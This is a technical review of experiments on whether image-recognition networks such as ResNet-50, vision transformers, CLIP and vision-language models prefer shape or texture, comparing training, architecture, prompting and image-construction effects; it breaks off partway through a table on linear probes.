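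Both networks learned the shape labels about as easily as the texture labels. The Navon figures give the cleanest comparison because both tasks use the same 26 letters and differ only in scale. On these figures, both networks were at least as accurate on the large letter as on the small ones, and AlexNet learned the large letter with less data and in less time. Hermann's team advises caution in comparing the two tasks on the other two sets, because nobody knows how well even a perfect observer could recover each cue.

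A network might have solved the shape task by recognising small fragments, such as an ear. To test this, the researchers trained BagNet-17, which uses only patches of 17 × 17 pixels, on both tasks. It learned texture better than shape on the original set and on the Navon figures. The shape task therefore seems to require larger regions, though not necessarily the whole outline.

From these results, Hermann and colleagues conclude that the texture bias comes from training on ImageNet and not from the way CNNs work. Their later experiments give strong support for the role of ImageNet training, but this one can't show that the architecture plays no part. Only one cue predicted the label in each task, so a network trained on shape labels had to use shape or fail. The experiment therefore shows what CNNs can learn, but not which cue they would use if both cues predicted the label.

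### Crops, colour, blur and noise

In ImageNet photographs, shape and texture both usually predict the class. Hermann and colleagues changed how reliable each cue was by using augmentation, the standard practice of randomly altering training images so that a network never trains on exactly the same image twice.

The most common augmentation is the random crop, which cuts out a rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph and enlarges it to full size. A small crop from a picture of a cat may contain only fur, but it is still labeled "cat". Because the crops almost always include fur but often lose the outline, texture becomes the more reliable cue.

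Replacing random crops with a fixed centre crop raised the score of all four networks tested. ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, AlexNet from 28.2% to 37.5%, VGG-16 from 11.2% to 15.8%, and Inception-ResNet v2 from 23.1% to 27.9%. Shape match also rose for all four, so the higher scores aren't only due to fewer texture answers. But ImageNet accuracy fell by 3 to 9 points, because random crops help prevent a network from memorising its training images.

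Other augmentations make texture less reliable. Distorting the colours of half the training images raised ResNet-50's score to 25.8%, blurring them to 25.2%, and adding random noise to 30.7%. Rotating the images made no difference. Hermann's team then combined the useful changes, adding one at a time:

| Change added to the previous row | Shape match | Texture match | Score | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet |
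|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Each distortion on 75% of images instead of 50% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| 270 epochs instead of 90 | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

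Shape answers more than tripled and texture answers fell by half, while the share of answers that matched neither cue stayed between 38% and 45%. Random errors could not have produced this pattern, so it reflects a real change of preference. The first three changes nearly doubled the score and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Most of the drop in accuracy came with the larger crops and stronger distortions.

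A high score can come with an even smaller loss of accuracy. Hermann's team also tested SimCLR, which trains a network without labels by teaching it to represent two altered copies of a photograph as similar. It scored 37.0%, more than the other label-free methods they tried on ResNet-50. But a network trained with ordinary labels and SimCLR's augmentations scored 40.4%, with an ImageNet accuracy of 76.3%, so the high score is due to the augmentations rather than the label-free task.

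Researchers have taken a special interest in blur because babies see poorly at first, which might push them towards large-scale shape. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) trained eight copies of AlexNet with half of the images blurred throughout training. The networks became about as good as people at recognising blurred photographs, but their texture bias shrank only slightly. Blur alone also had a small effect in Hermann's experiments. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports more success with a training schedule modelled on several aspects of how infant vision matures. It gives the median of the category scores rather than one score over all images, so its figures are not directly comparable with those above.

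The newest large comparison, in which Kim and colleagues tested 32 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, gave less consistent results. On the original set, networks trained with distorted textures or with mixed and masked images preferred shape significantly more than the baseline. Three networks trained specifically to favour shape did not differ significantly from the baseline (p = 0.18), but twelve with adversarial training differed significantly and by a wide margin. Kim and colleagues consider this a fault of the test, because adversarial training is not designed to promote a shape preference.

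A non-significant result from only three networks means little, especially when the score rose from 22% to 81% in one of the best-known cases. The adversarial result is also less strange than Kim's team suggests, because a network that has learned to ignore small pixel changes has probably also learned to ignore some fine texture. Its score would then rise even if it recognized shapes no better.

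### Comparing architectures

Hermann and colleagues found that the score differed less between architectures than between kinds of augmentation. Among 16 accurate networks trained with the same settings, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a higher shape match and a higher score, but texture match was unrelated to accuracy.

This trend is the opposite of the one in the augmentation results, where a higher score usually meant lower accuracy. Both trends can be real, because a better architecture can extract more information of every kind from the same photographs, while an augmentation that hides texture removes information that is useful on ImageNet. Kim and colleagues found the same two trends in 2026 but see them as a sign that the original set is unreliable.

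Making networks more like the brain did not reliably raise the score. The CORnet networks are modelled on the layout of the visual areas in primates. CORnet-Z, the simplest, scored 14.9%. CORnet-R, in which later responses feed back into earlier processing, scored 36.7%. CORnet-S, the best match to brain recordings and behaviour, scored only 20.3%.

Hermann's team also tested whether convolution causes texture bias by replacing every convolutional layer in a ResNet-50 with local attention. Attention calculates how much weight to give each neighbouring position separately for each image, whereas a convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image. The attention network scored 20.2%, against 23.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained the same way, so fixed filters are probably not the cause. But each attention layer used only neighbourhoods of 7 × 7 positions, so the experiment doesn't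 show whether building up an image from small neighbourhoods favours texture.

### The argument that convolution is to blame

*Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* argues that texture bias is rooted in architecture rather than in data or optimisation alone. The paper accompanies *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam's (2026) presentation at the machine-learning conference ICML. It is partly a reply to Burgert and colleagues, who deny that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture.

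The argument rests on two features of CNNs. Filters cover small regions, so the network can detect local patterns from the first layer but can relate distant parts only much later. Pooling, which keeps the strongest response in each neighbourhood, then discards the exact positions that make up an outline. Kayyam expects more data or augmentation to change the networks' answers but not this mechanism, and expects the networks to return to texture when the images change.

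To isolate the architecture, Kayyam built a very simple world of images measuring 28 × 28 pixels. Each contains either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at a random size and position. During training the pairing never varies, so a network can answer perfectly by using shape, texture or both. After 5,000 such images, the networks faced four tests:

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
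| Both cues agree | A square with stripes |
| Conflict | A square with dots |
| Texture only | Stripes over the whole image |
| Shape only | A square without its texture |

All the networks classified images almost perfectly when shape and texture agreed. When the two conflicted, the networks followed texture, so their accuracy measured by shape fell sharply. They were also more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone. The results are averages over ten runs without augmentation, so random crops can't explain the preference for texture.

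This experiment improves on the earlier learning experiment because the networks could use either cue, but it gives much weaker support to the claim about convolution. Kayyam also trained a vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron, a network that connects every pixel to every unit in the next layer and has no filters or pooling. Texture alone beat shape alone in these networks too. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause of the texture bias, and something about the images seems a more likely cause.

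The images favour texture because stripes and dots differ in almost every small patch of the object, while a square and a circle of the same size differ mainly at the corners. At 28 × 28 pixels, a small circle and a small square differ by only a few pixels. Before attributing the preference to architecture, an experimenter would have to make the two cues equally easy to use. Using two very similar textures with two very different shapes, such as a star and a thin bar, might well reverse the result.

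Kayyam's fourth network was a sparse CNN, which suppresses all but a few of its responses. It used shape more than the ordinary CNN did, although the data were the same, so architecture has some influence. The advantage disappeared on textured versions of two standard datasets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

Kayyam hopes other designs will do better, including capsule networks, which represent how parts fit together into wholes. But *Are Capsule Networks Texture or Shape Biased?* compared several of them with CNNs on cue-conflict images, and the results went against the expectation that capsule networks would favour shape.

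A simpler change is to spread out the positions that a layer compares. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) did this to the pooling steps of a trained ResNeXt-50 without changing its filters. After they trained a new final layer, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on traffic signs and 0.5 on silhouettes but fell by 12.8 on dog breeds. They did not use cue-conflict images. The loss on dog breeds may also reflect damage to the network, because its filters had learned to work with the original spacing.

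### Why a network that can learn shape may still choose texture

Hermann's experiment shows that CNNs can learn shape, and Kayyam's shows that they may favor texture when both cues work. The way training proceeds explains why both can be true. With two classes and the usual loss function, each image produces a correction whose strength is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. An untrained network has $p = 0.5$, so the correction has a strength of 0.5. If the network then learns that stripes indicate "square" and $p$ rises to 0.99, the correction falls to 0.01, one fiftieth of its original strength. The network could still learn about corners, but such a small correction puts very little pressure on it to do so.

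If texture does not predict the label, as in Hermann's shape task, the corrections stay large until the network learns to use shape. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence for a stronger claim, that easily read features can suppress harder ones even when the harder ones predict the class better.

On this account, the result depends on which cue is easier for a given network to use in given images, so data and architecture are not entirely separate explanations. Navon figures, which are large letters made of small letters, would allow a fairer test than squares and circles. An experimenter could train networks on figures whose large and small letters match, such as an H made of H's, and then test them on an H made of S's. Both cues would come from the same alphabet, so a remaining preference for the small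 letters would be better evidence of the architecture's effect.

### Transformers and CLIP

Later models provide two comparisons that bear on this question. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested a wide range of them on the 1,200 conflict images. Several are versions of CLIP, which learns to match photographs with their captions. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with the words "cat", "dog" and so on. The last four models in the table are vision-language models, which join an image network to a large language model and answer questions in words. The match rates follow from the published scores and the share of answers that matched either cue:

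| Model | Shape match | Texture match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 15.0% | 52.3% | 22.3% |
| Vision transformer ViT-B/16 | 28.9% | 34.8% | 45.4% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 14.9% | 56.9% | 20.8% |
| CLIP with a large vision transformer | 50.1% | 33.7% | 59.8% |
| The same, then trained on ImageNet | 26.6% | 56.2% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4V | 33.4% | 36.3% | 47.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 48.9% | 33.7% | 59.2% |
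| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 61.0% | 28.3% | 68.3% |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 53.3% | 18.9% | 73.8% |

Neither training data nor architecture can explain the scores by itself. The two unmodified CLIP models learned from captions in the same way, yet their scores differ by 39 points. Captions alone therefore don't remove the texture bias, and architecture seems to matter a good deal, although the transformer is also a much larger network. Further training on ImageNet cut the transformer's score from 59.8% to 32.1% without any change of architecture. Its shape answers fell by nearly half, and texture answers replaced them.

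The same effect may explain another result that Kim and colleagues cite as evidence against the original set. They expected three transformers from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, to show a clear shape bias, but only one had a score significantly different from 50%. However, they had added a final layer trained on ImageNet labels, and that training may also have lowered these scores, even though it left the rest of each network unchanged.

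### Changing the preference with a prompt

For the vision-language models, Gavrikov and colleagues showed each image with a lettered list of the 16 categories and asked, "Which option best describes the image?" Apart from GPT-4V, the models that followed the instructions scored between 52.9% and 73.8%. Most preferred shape, but all scored far below the volunteers in the 2019 study, who scored 95.9%. InternVL gave more shape answers than InstructBLIP, but InstructBLIP had the highest score because it gave far fewer texture answers. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced them.

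Much of the preference seems to come from the image network. Where the researchers could test that network alone, its score was less than ten points above or below the complete model's.

Unlike a CNN, a vision-language model can take instructions. Gavrikov and colleagues asked for "the primary shape" or "the primary texture" in the image. They also used a second language model to propose new prompts and revise them based on the resulting scores. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the score ranged from 49% to 72%, with little change in the share of answers that matched either cue. Requests for texture usually had more effect than requests for shape, perhaps because the models already leaned towards shape. The search used the test images, so the range shows what some prompt can achieve on this set, not what a prompt chosen in advance would achieve.

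People's scores changed by a similar amount. According to Gavrikov and colleagues, telling volunteers in the 2019 experiment to use texture lowered their score from 96% to about 70%. But those volunteers often couldn't identify the texture, and the models' resistance may have a different cause.

In 2026, Gavrikov and colleagues looked for that reason in newer models, including Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4. They tested seven conflicts other than shape against texture, one of which is fairly close to it. Each image in that test combines the coarse pattern of light and dark from one photograph with the fine detail of another. People chose the coarse pattern in 79.5% of cases. Gemma-4-12B chose it in 44.1%, and in 56.5% when the prompt asked for it. By contrast, when two photographs were side by side, asking for the left or the right one worked almost every time.

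Prompts tended to fail for cues that a simple classifier could barely detect in the image network's output, because a language model can't select information that hardly reaches it. Gavrikov and colleagues therefore trained a few extra inputs to the image network, keeping its existing weights fixed. With these inputs, the models followed the requested cue in 87% to 99% of cases when coarse detail conflicted with fine detail or foreground with background, compared with at most 68% for prompts.

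## What happens when the texture is moved or the images are made another way

Changing only the images can shift a network's score as much as changing its training, architecture or prompts. On the original cue-conflict set, a ResNet-50 predicts the texture class much more often than the shape class, but it predicts the shape class slightly more often once the background around the object is painted white.

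### Texture in the background

In the original set, style transfer redraws the whole picture, so elephant skin covers the white background as well as the cat. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours texture, because CNNs collect local evidence from every position in the image, and a texture that fills the image supplies more of it than a shape that occupies only a part. In one of their examples, an airplane is given the texture of clocks, and the clocks cover both the airplane and the background.

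An invented example shows how much this could matter. Divide a 224 × 224 image into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels. Suppose the cat covers 60 of them, and 30 of those contain a telling piece of contour, such as an ear. A simple network adds one point to "elephant" for every square with elephant skin and four points to "cat" for every square with a telling contour:

| Version of the image | Squares with elephant skin | Squares with a telling contour | Points for "elephant" | Points for "cat" | Answer |
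|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture everywhere | 196 | 30 | 196 | 120 | Elephant |
| White background | 60 | 30 | 60 | 120 | Cat |

The network gives a contour square four times the weight of a texture square in both versions, but its answer changes from texture to shape when the background is white. For a shape answer, a contour square needs more than 6.5 times the weight of a texture square when the texture is everywhere, but only more than twice the weight on a white background. A white background does not guarantee a shape answer, because a network that gave both kinds of square equal weight would answer "elephant" both times.

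BagNets average the scores of separate patches. ResNet-50 also averages its last responses over 49 positions, but each response can draw on a large part of the image. AlexNet and VGG-16 have separate weights for each position in their final layers instead of averaging. But VGG-16 was the most texture-biased of the four networks in the 2019 study, so simple averaging can't fully explain texture bias.

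### Fading the background

Tartaglini and colleagues tested the effect of the background directly. They took the outline of each object from the silhouettes that Geirhos's team had published and used it to cover the background of the matching cue-conflict image with white. A number $\alpha$ set how opaque the white was. For a background pixel with the original value $x$, the new value is

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha \cdot \text{white}$$

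At $\alpha = 0$ the image is unchanged, and at $\alpha = 1$ the object appears on a plain white background, still covered in the other object's texture. The team made six versions of the set, increasing $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in equal steps.

The researchers scored the networks with triplets, testing whether each network represents an image as more similar to one with the same shape or to one with the same texture. The networks differed in design and training. SAYCam-S, for example, is a CNN trained without labels on video from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Another network was a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a method that also uses no labels. As a baseline, they averaged the results of ten untrained ResNet-50s with random filters.

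| Network | Training | Shape decisions, texture everywhere | Shape decisions, white background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 2% | Slightly above 50% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | Well below 50% | 70–80% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 400 million images with captions | Well below 50% | 70–80% |
| SAYCam-S | Video from one child | Well below 50% | 70–80% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | Photographs without labels | Slightly above 50% | Nearly 100% |
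| ResNet-50 | None | Slightly above 50% | Well above 50% |

Every network made more shape decisions at each step. The background therefore has a large effect, and for most of these networks it determines whether shape decisions are above or below 50%. But the supervised ResNet-50, the kind of network the original claim was about, stayed texture-biased until nearly the end of the series and finished with only a slight shape bias.

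Tartaglini's team suggests that DINO scores high because it is trained on blurred and recoloured copies of photographs. Such changes to the training images also raised the scores of Hermann's networks.

Painting the background white removes its texture, gives the object a crisp outline that style transfer had partly obscured, and makes the image more like the source photographs, which showed objects on white. Any of these changes could explain the rise in shape decisions. Filling the background with a third, meaningless texture of similar contrast would remove the elephant skin there without sharpening the outline as much.

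The result doesn't seem to depend on the triplet method. Tartaglini's team repeated the experiment on the supervised networks with the original classification rule and found a very similar pattern, though they give no figures. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks on the white-background images, using a classification score adjusted for accuracy on shape. The scores rose consistently and substantially. For ordinary networks, whitening the background raised the score about as much as training on stylised photographs raised it on the unchanged images.

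Stylised training takes many passes through more than a million images, while switching to a white background leaves the network unchanged. A researcher who sees a large gain in shape bias therefore needs to know that both networks were tested on the same version of the images.

People gave shape answers on the original set even though texture covered the background. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that this may be because people separate an object from its surroundings and networks have trouble doing so. A plain grey cat on a background of elephant skin would test this, because a network that still answered "elephant" would be using texture that isn't part of the object.

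### Changing the size and position

The untrained ResNet-50 can't recognise any object, so its high score must come from something simpler than recognising shapes, most likely overlap between the images. In the first experiment, the anchor image and its shape match had the same silhouette in the same place, so their white regions matched pixel for pixel. The texture match had a different silhouette, and its white region was in a different place.

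Tartaglini and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on the white-background images. They shrank the objects to as little as 20% of their original size and either centred them all or placed each one at random. If 20% refers to width, the smallest objects had 4% of their original area.

With centred objects, all the networks made 90% to 100% shape decisions at the smallest size. At full size, the range was 60% to 100%, and the supervised ResNet-50 fell the most. With random positions, the scores varied more between networks but stayed above 50%. The full-size objects filled the frame and could not be moved, so they don't test the effect of position.

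The researchers conclude that overlap does not drive the preference for shape. Their evidence shows that exact overlap isn't necessary, but not that the networks recognised the shapes. Two copies of a silhouette have the same area and the same mixture of straight and curved edges wherever they are, so the networks could have relied on those properties instead.

The networks made fewer shape decisions about larger objects. This fits the explanation based on the amount of texture, because a larger object shows a larger and more detailed patch of its texture. Tartaglini's team also suggests that each filter or image patch covers a smaller part of a large object, which could make its overall shape harder to detect. Both explanations imply that a network's shape bias depends on the size of the object.

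### New shapes and new textures

The third experiment came closest to the tests with children, which use objects the child has never seen. Tartaglini and colleagues combined 16 simple invented shapes with 16 textures from Phil Brodatz's well-known album of surface photographs. They cut a random patch of the texture for each image, so two images with the same texture did not match pixel for pixel. Each of the 256 images had 15 possible shape matches and 15 possible texture matches, which makes 256 × 15 × 15 = 57,600 triplets.

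The networks made fewer shape decisions here than with the familiar objects. All of them favoured shape when the shapes were small and centred, but most favoured it less as the shapes grew, and some preferred texture at the largest sizes. DINO instead made more shape decisions as the shapes grew, which the researchers could not explain. Placing the shapes at random positions lowered the scores of every network except the supervised ResNet-50, which behaved the same in both conditions.

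The third experiment, which used new shapes in random positions, was the first in which the untrained ResNet-50 made shape decisions about 50% of the time. This makes it the easiest to interpret, because any preference above that level must come from training. The trained ResNet-50, the ViT and CLIP all made more shape decisions than their untrained counterparts, which Tartaglini's team takes as a sign that training gave them some sensitivity to shape.

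On the familiar objects, by contrast, ImageNet training moved ResNet-50 towards texture relative to the untrained network. With a white background and full-size objects, the untrained network preferred shape fairly strongly, while the trained one preferred it only slightly. One explanation is that ImageNet had taught the network to recognise the familiar objects' textures, such as elephant skin, but not the Brodatz textures.

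A score of 50% is therefore a poor dividing line between shape and texture bias in triplet tests. If an untrained network scores 70% on a set of images, a trained network's score of 60% is not useful evidence of a shape bias. Classification tests don't have this problem, because guessing scores about 50%.

### Filled silhouettes

Earlier researchers had put textured objects on white backgrounds, and their results favoured shape less. Geirhos and colleagues also used this method in a control experiment. They kept the texture picture where an object's silhouette was black and made everything else white. For more variety, they rotated each of their 48 texture pictures by ten different angles to make 480 textures. Thirty-two people then classified 160 images each and never saw the same silhouette twice.

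People again preferred shape. The four CNNs still preferred texture, but less strongly than on the style-transfer images. The published text gives no percentages. The experiment shows that the difference between people and CNNs does not depend on style transfer or on texture in the background, although the size of the texture bias depends on how the images are made.

Rotating the textures may have made some of them harder to recognise. Bottles in ImageNet photographs mostly stand upright, so a CNN might be less able to recognise a wall of sideways bottles, whereas elephant skin looks much the same at any angle. Comparing textures that have a usual orientation with those that don't would show whether rotation contributed to the smaller bias.

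Baker and colleagues made a similar set by hand in 2018. They took 40 silhouettes, half animals and half man-made objects, and covered each with a texture from a photograph of something else. The set included a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, a camel with zebra stripes and an otter filled with a speedometer. They used VGG-19 to classify the images among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In pilot tests, people readily named every shape.

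VGG-19's top choice matched the shape in five of the 40 images, the texture in four and neither in the other 31. On average, the correct shape ranked 209th. For the airplane with otter fur, VGG-19's top three choices were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook", and it gave "airplane" a probability of about 0.000002.

Whether this result favours shape or texture depends on how it is scored. The usual shape-bias score counts only the nine images that got a shape or texture answer. Five of those answers were shape, which gives a score of 56%, a slight preference for shape. Baker's team also compared the probabilities of the two labels on every image, however small. VGG-19 gave the texture label the higher probability on 23 images and the shape label on 17, a shape score of 42.5%. Neither score is far enough from 50% to establish a preference. Forty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven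 as 23 to 17 about 43% of the time.

The difference between animals and man-made objects is much clearer:

| Measure | Man-made shapes | Animal shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Shape label more probable than texture label | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Shape label among the top five | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Average probability of the shape label | 17.9% | 1.75% |
| Average probability of the texture label | 3.2% | 3.7% |
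| Average rank of the shape label | 86.7 | 330.5 |
| Average rank of the texture label | 250.0 | 65.3 |

Baker and colleagues offer three possible reasons. First, sofas come in many fabrics, while leopards nearly always have the same fur, so training may teach a network to give less weight to the texture of man-made objects. Second, animals bend and turn, so their outlines are less reliable. Third, the network may use only local shape, which is distinctive in some man-made objects but similar from one animal to another. The first two explanations would make the preference a sensible response to ImageNet photographs rather than a general weakness with shape.

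The mixture of categories can therefore change the overall score. If VGG-19 favoured shape for 70% of man-made objects and 15% of animals, its score on the original cue-conflict set, which has 11 man-made categories and five animals, would be (11 × 70% + 5 × 15%)/16, or about 53%. The score would move from below 50% to above it, even though the rates for man-made objects and animals stayed the same. This rough calculation does not account for the large differences between objects within each group. VGG-19 recognised the abacus and the trombone almost as confidently as in ordinary photographs, but for more than half of the man-made objects, the correct category was not among its top five choices.

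### Why similar images gave different results

The white-background images of Tartaglini's team and the filled silhouettes of Geirhos's team have the same outlines, plain backgrounds, and textures from the same 48 pictures. Yet ResNet-50 slightly favoured shape on the first set and texture on the second. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, but the images also differ inside the outline.

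The white mask keeps the contours inside the object, such as the cat's eyes and mouth, whereas a filled silhouette keeps only the outer edge. A filled silhouette therefore removes the part of the shape used by a network that recognises cats by their faces.

Style transfer breaks up the texture picture and redraws it to fit the cat, but a stencil copies the picture intact, so the outline can contain complete, recognisable pieces of another object. The otter filled with a speedometer is an obvious example, and the little bottles in the original set have the same problem.

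Tartaglini and colleagues give both reasons to explain why their results differ from the earlier ones. Both are convincing, but none of these experiments tests them separately. One way to do that would be to cut the texture from the finished style-transfer images with a stencil of another shape, which would remove the inner contours without restoring the original picture. Another would be to draw the cat's eyes and legs on top of an ordinary filled silhouette, which would restore the contours but leave the texture intact.

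### Objects rendered in three dimensions

Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, came closer to isolating the shape cues inside an object's outline by using computer models of objects instead of photographs. In a photograph of an elephant, the shading that reveals its form is hard to separate from the pattern of its skin. A computer model of an elephant can have a blank white surface, so that all its light and dark areas come from its form and the lighting.

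Cutler's team chose ten categories, five of animals and five of man-made objects, with ten models in each. They rendered every model from 12 directions on a black background. They then multiplied each of these 1,200 pictures by 100 texture photographs, pixel by pixel:

$$\text{new pixel} = \text{brightness of the white model} \times \text{texture pixel}$$

The texture is darker where the object is in shadow. In a second version without shading, the brightness is 1 everywhere on the object and 0 everywhere else, which leaves a filled silhouette. Each version has 120,000 images, and the two differ only in shading and in the shadows that one part of the object casts on another.

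They tested five networks: three ResNet-50s with different training, a vision transformer called ViT-16, and Swin, a transformer that compares patches mainly within small windows. They added up the probabilities within each of the ten categories and took the highest total as the answer. The figures below are shape-bias scores, converted from the texture-bias scores in the paper:

| Network | Outline only | With shading |
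|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 56% | 69% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 58% | 72% |
| ResNet-50, blurred ImageNet | 59% | 70% |
| Average of all five networks | 56% | 70% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 favoured shape even when the shape was only an outline. Of the five networks, only Swin favoured texture on these images, and it favoured shape once shading was added. Training on stylised photographs made little difference, although training on them alone had raised the score on the original set from 22% to 81%. The two results are not exactly comparable, because the network here was also trained on ordinary photographs.

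About half of the gain from shading reflects weaker responses to texture. On average, shape match rose from 35% to 46% and texture match fell from 27% to 19%. The rise in shape match alone would have increased the score from 56% to 63%, and the fall in texture match alone would have increased it to 65%. Multiplying the texture by the shading darkens parts of it, which may have made it harder for the networks to recognise.

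A tenth of the combinations give an object a texture from its own category, such as an elephant with elephant skin, which could affect all of these scores. The researchers left such images out of the test with people but do not mention leaving them out for the networks. If they counted these images as both shape and texture answers, the scores would move closer to 50%, and the real preference for shape would be slightly stronger than reported.

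The 125 students did a different task. They were told to name the shape in 160 images and then the texture in another 160. With only an outline, they named 87% of the shapes and 56% of the textures correctly. Shading raised accuracy to 92% for shape and by about two points for texture. These figures measure how well the students could name each cue, not which one they would have chosen if asked simply what they saw.

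The comparison with networks is therefore uneven, as Cutler and colleagues acknowledge. They respond that people correctly identified more shapes than the networks did shapes and textures combined. This rules out that the networks recognised shapes as well as people did but sometimes output the texture label instead. It is still plausible that the networks recognised more shapes than their labels showed, and the researchers' own later experiment supports this.

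In that experiment, further training on the shaded images, with the shape as the correct label, raised ViT-16's accuracy on shape from 62% to 97.7%. Only the final layer was changed, so the earlier layers already carried much of the information needed to classify by shape. The 97.7% figure is inflated because training and testing used the same 100 shape models and 100 textures. Accuracy on outlines alone was about 83%.

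Cutler's team also tested what the shading contributes. They sorted the images into familiar views, such as an elephant from the side, and unfamiliar ones, such as an elephant from behind. People named familiar views correctly about 95% of the time, with no significant difference between shaded and unshaded images. For unfamiliar views, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. Shading helped the networks more on familiar views, where accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, than on unfamiliar ones, where it rose by about 8.

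The researchers conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, which helps most when the outline is ambiguous. Networks seem to use shading as another surface pattern that makes the image look more like their training photographs. If so, some of the extra "shape" answers come from a cue that works rather like texture. However, people had little room to improve on familiar views, so the contrast between their results and the networks' may be less sharp than it appears.

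### Signal strength

The results so far fit a simple rule, which also has experimental support: CNNs favour whichever feature has the stronger signal and the lower noise, whether that feature is shape, texture or colour. The signal is how much a feature differs between classes, and the noise is how much it varies within a class. If a measurement has the average $\mu_1$ for one class and $\mu_2$ for another, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for both, its strength is

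$$d' = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sigma}$$

Adding measurements from many places strengthens the signal relative to the noise. With $n$ independent squares of texture, the difference between the averages grows by a factor of $n$ and the noise only by $\sqrt{n}$, so $d'$ grows by $\sqrt{n}$. In the invented example of the cat, if each square of elephant skin has a $d'$ of 0.2, the 196 squares of the full image give a $d'$ of 2.8, enough to tell two textures apart 92% of the time. The 60 squares that remain on a white background give 1.55, or 78%. Neighbouring squares of the same skin are not independent, so the true difference between the two images would be smaller.

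This rule explains why a white background, a smaller object and added shading raise the score. Each weakens the texture, strengthens the shape, or does both. The rule also explains why intact pieces of another object lower the score.

The idea of a texture bias still has meaning under this rule, because the strength of a signal depends on the network as well as the image. Elephant skin is a strong signal for a network trained on ImageNet and a weak one for a network that has never seen an elephant. The rule risks being circular, though, if the only evidence that a cue is strong is that the network followed it. To avoid this, an experimenter has to measure the strength of each cue separately, for example by testing how well the network recognises it when the other cue is absent.

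Kim and colleagues put shape and texture in separate images and chose categories that people and networks could recognise. On these images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 49%, compared with 77% on the original set. They picked half the categories for distinctive shape and half for distinctive texture, which partly explains a result near 50%.

### How much of the texture bias remains

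The table lists the results for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the share that went to shape. The scoring rules differ, so only rows with the same rule are directly comparable, and then only roughly:

| Images | Scoring rule | Result for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original set (Geirhos and colleagues) | Classification, 16 categories | 22% |
| Filled silhouettes (Geirhos and colleagues) | Classification, 16 categories | Texture bias, but weaker |
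| Original set (Tartaglini and colleagues) | Triplets | 2% |
| Original set on white (Tartaglini and colleagues) | Triplets | Slightly above 50% |
| New shapes and textures (Tartaglini and colleagues) | Triplets | Falls as the shapes get larger |
| 3D models, outline only (Cutler and colleagues) | Classification, 10 categories | 56% |
| 3D models with shading (Cutler and colleagues) | Classification, 10 categories | 69% |
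| Shape and texture in separate images (Kim and colleagues) | Rank among all labels | 51% |

The claim that ImageNet-trained CNNs generally rely more on texture than shape does not hold when the images are changed in these ways. ResNet-50's shape bias can be above or below 50%, depending on how much of the image the texture covers, what shape information remains inside the outline, and which objects are in the set. A figure such as 22% therefore applies only to the original images.

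It is safer to claim only that texture can override a shape people recognise easily, and that it takes less texture to do this to an ImageNet-trained CNN than to a person. The best evidence is the filled-silhouette experiment of 2019, in which people and CNNs saw the same images, with no texture in the background and no instruction about which cue to use. People still preferred shape, while the CNNs still preferred texture. Tartaglini's six steps suggest that this difference is better expressed as how far the texture has to fade before the answer changes than as a single score. These studies didn't measure that point for people, who already answered by shape with the texture at full strength.

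## Whether a higher score means better use of shape

A score that depends on the background can still be useful for comparing networks on the same images. But if a new training method raises the score from 20% to 40%, the network doesn't necessarily make better use of shape, because it may rely on an eye or an ear rather than the whole outline. A network with a low score may also contain plenty of information about shape but classify images by texture.

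### Shape inside texture-biased networks

Hermann and colleagues looked for shape information inside networks that mostly classify images by texture. They showed the conflict images to an AlexNet and a ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet with centre crops. They trained two linear classifiers on each layer's responses, one to name the shape and one to name the texture, without changing the networks. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the responses, so it succeeds only if the layer already holds the information in a fairly simple form.

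The table compares the classifiers' accuracy on the last convolutional layer with the answers of the full networks. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

| Network | Shape, from the layer | Texture, from the layer | Shape match of the network | Texture match of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
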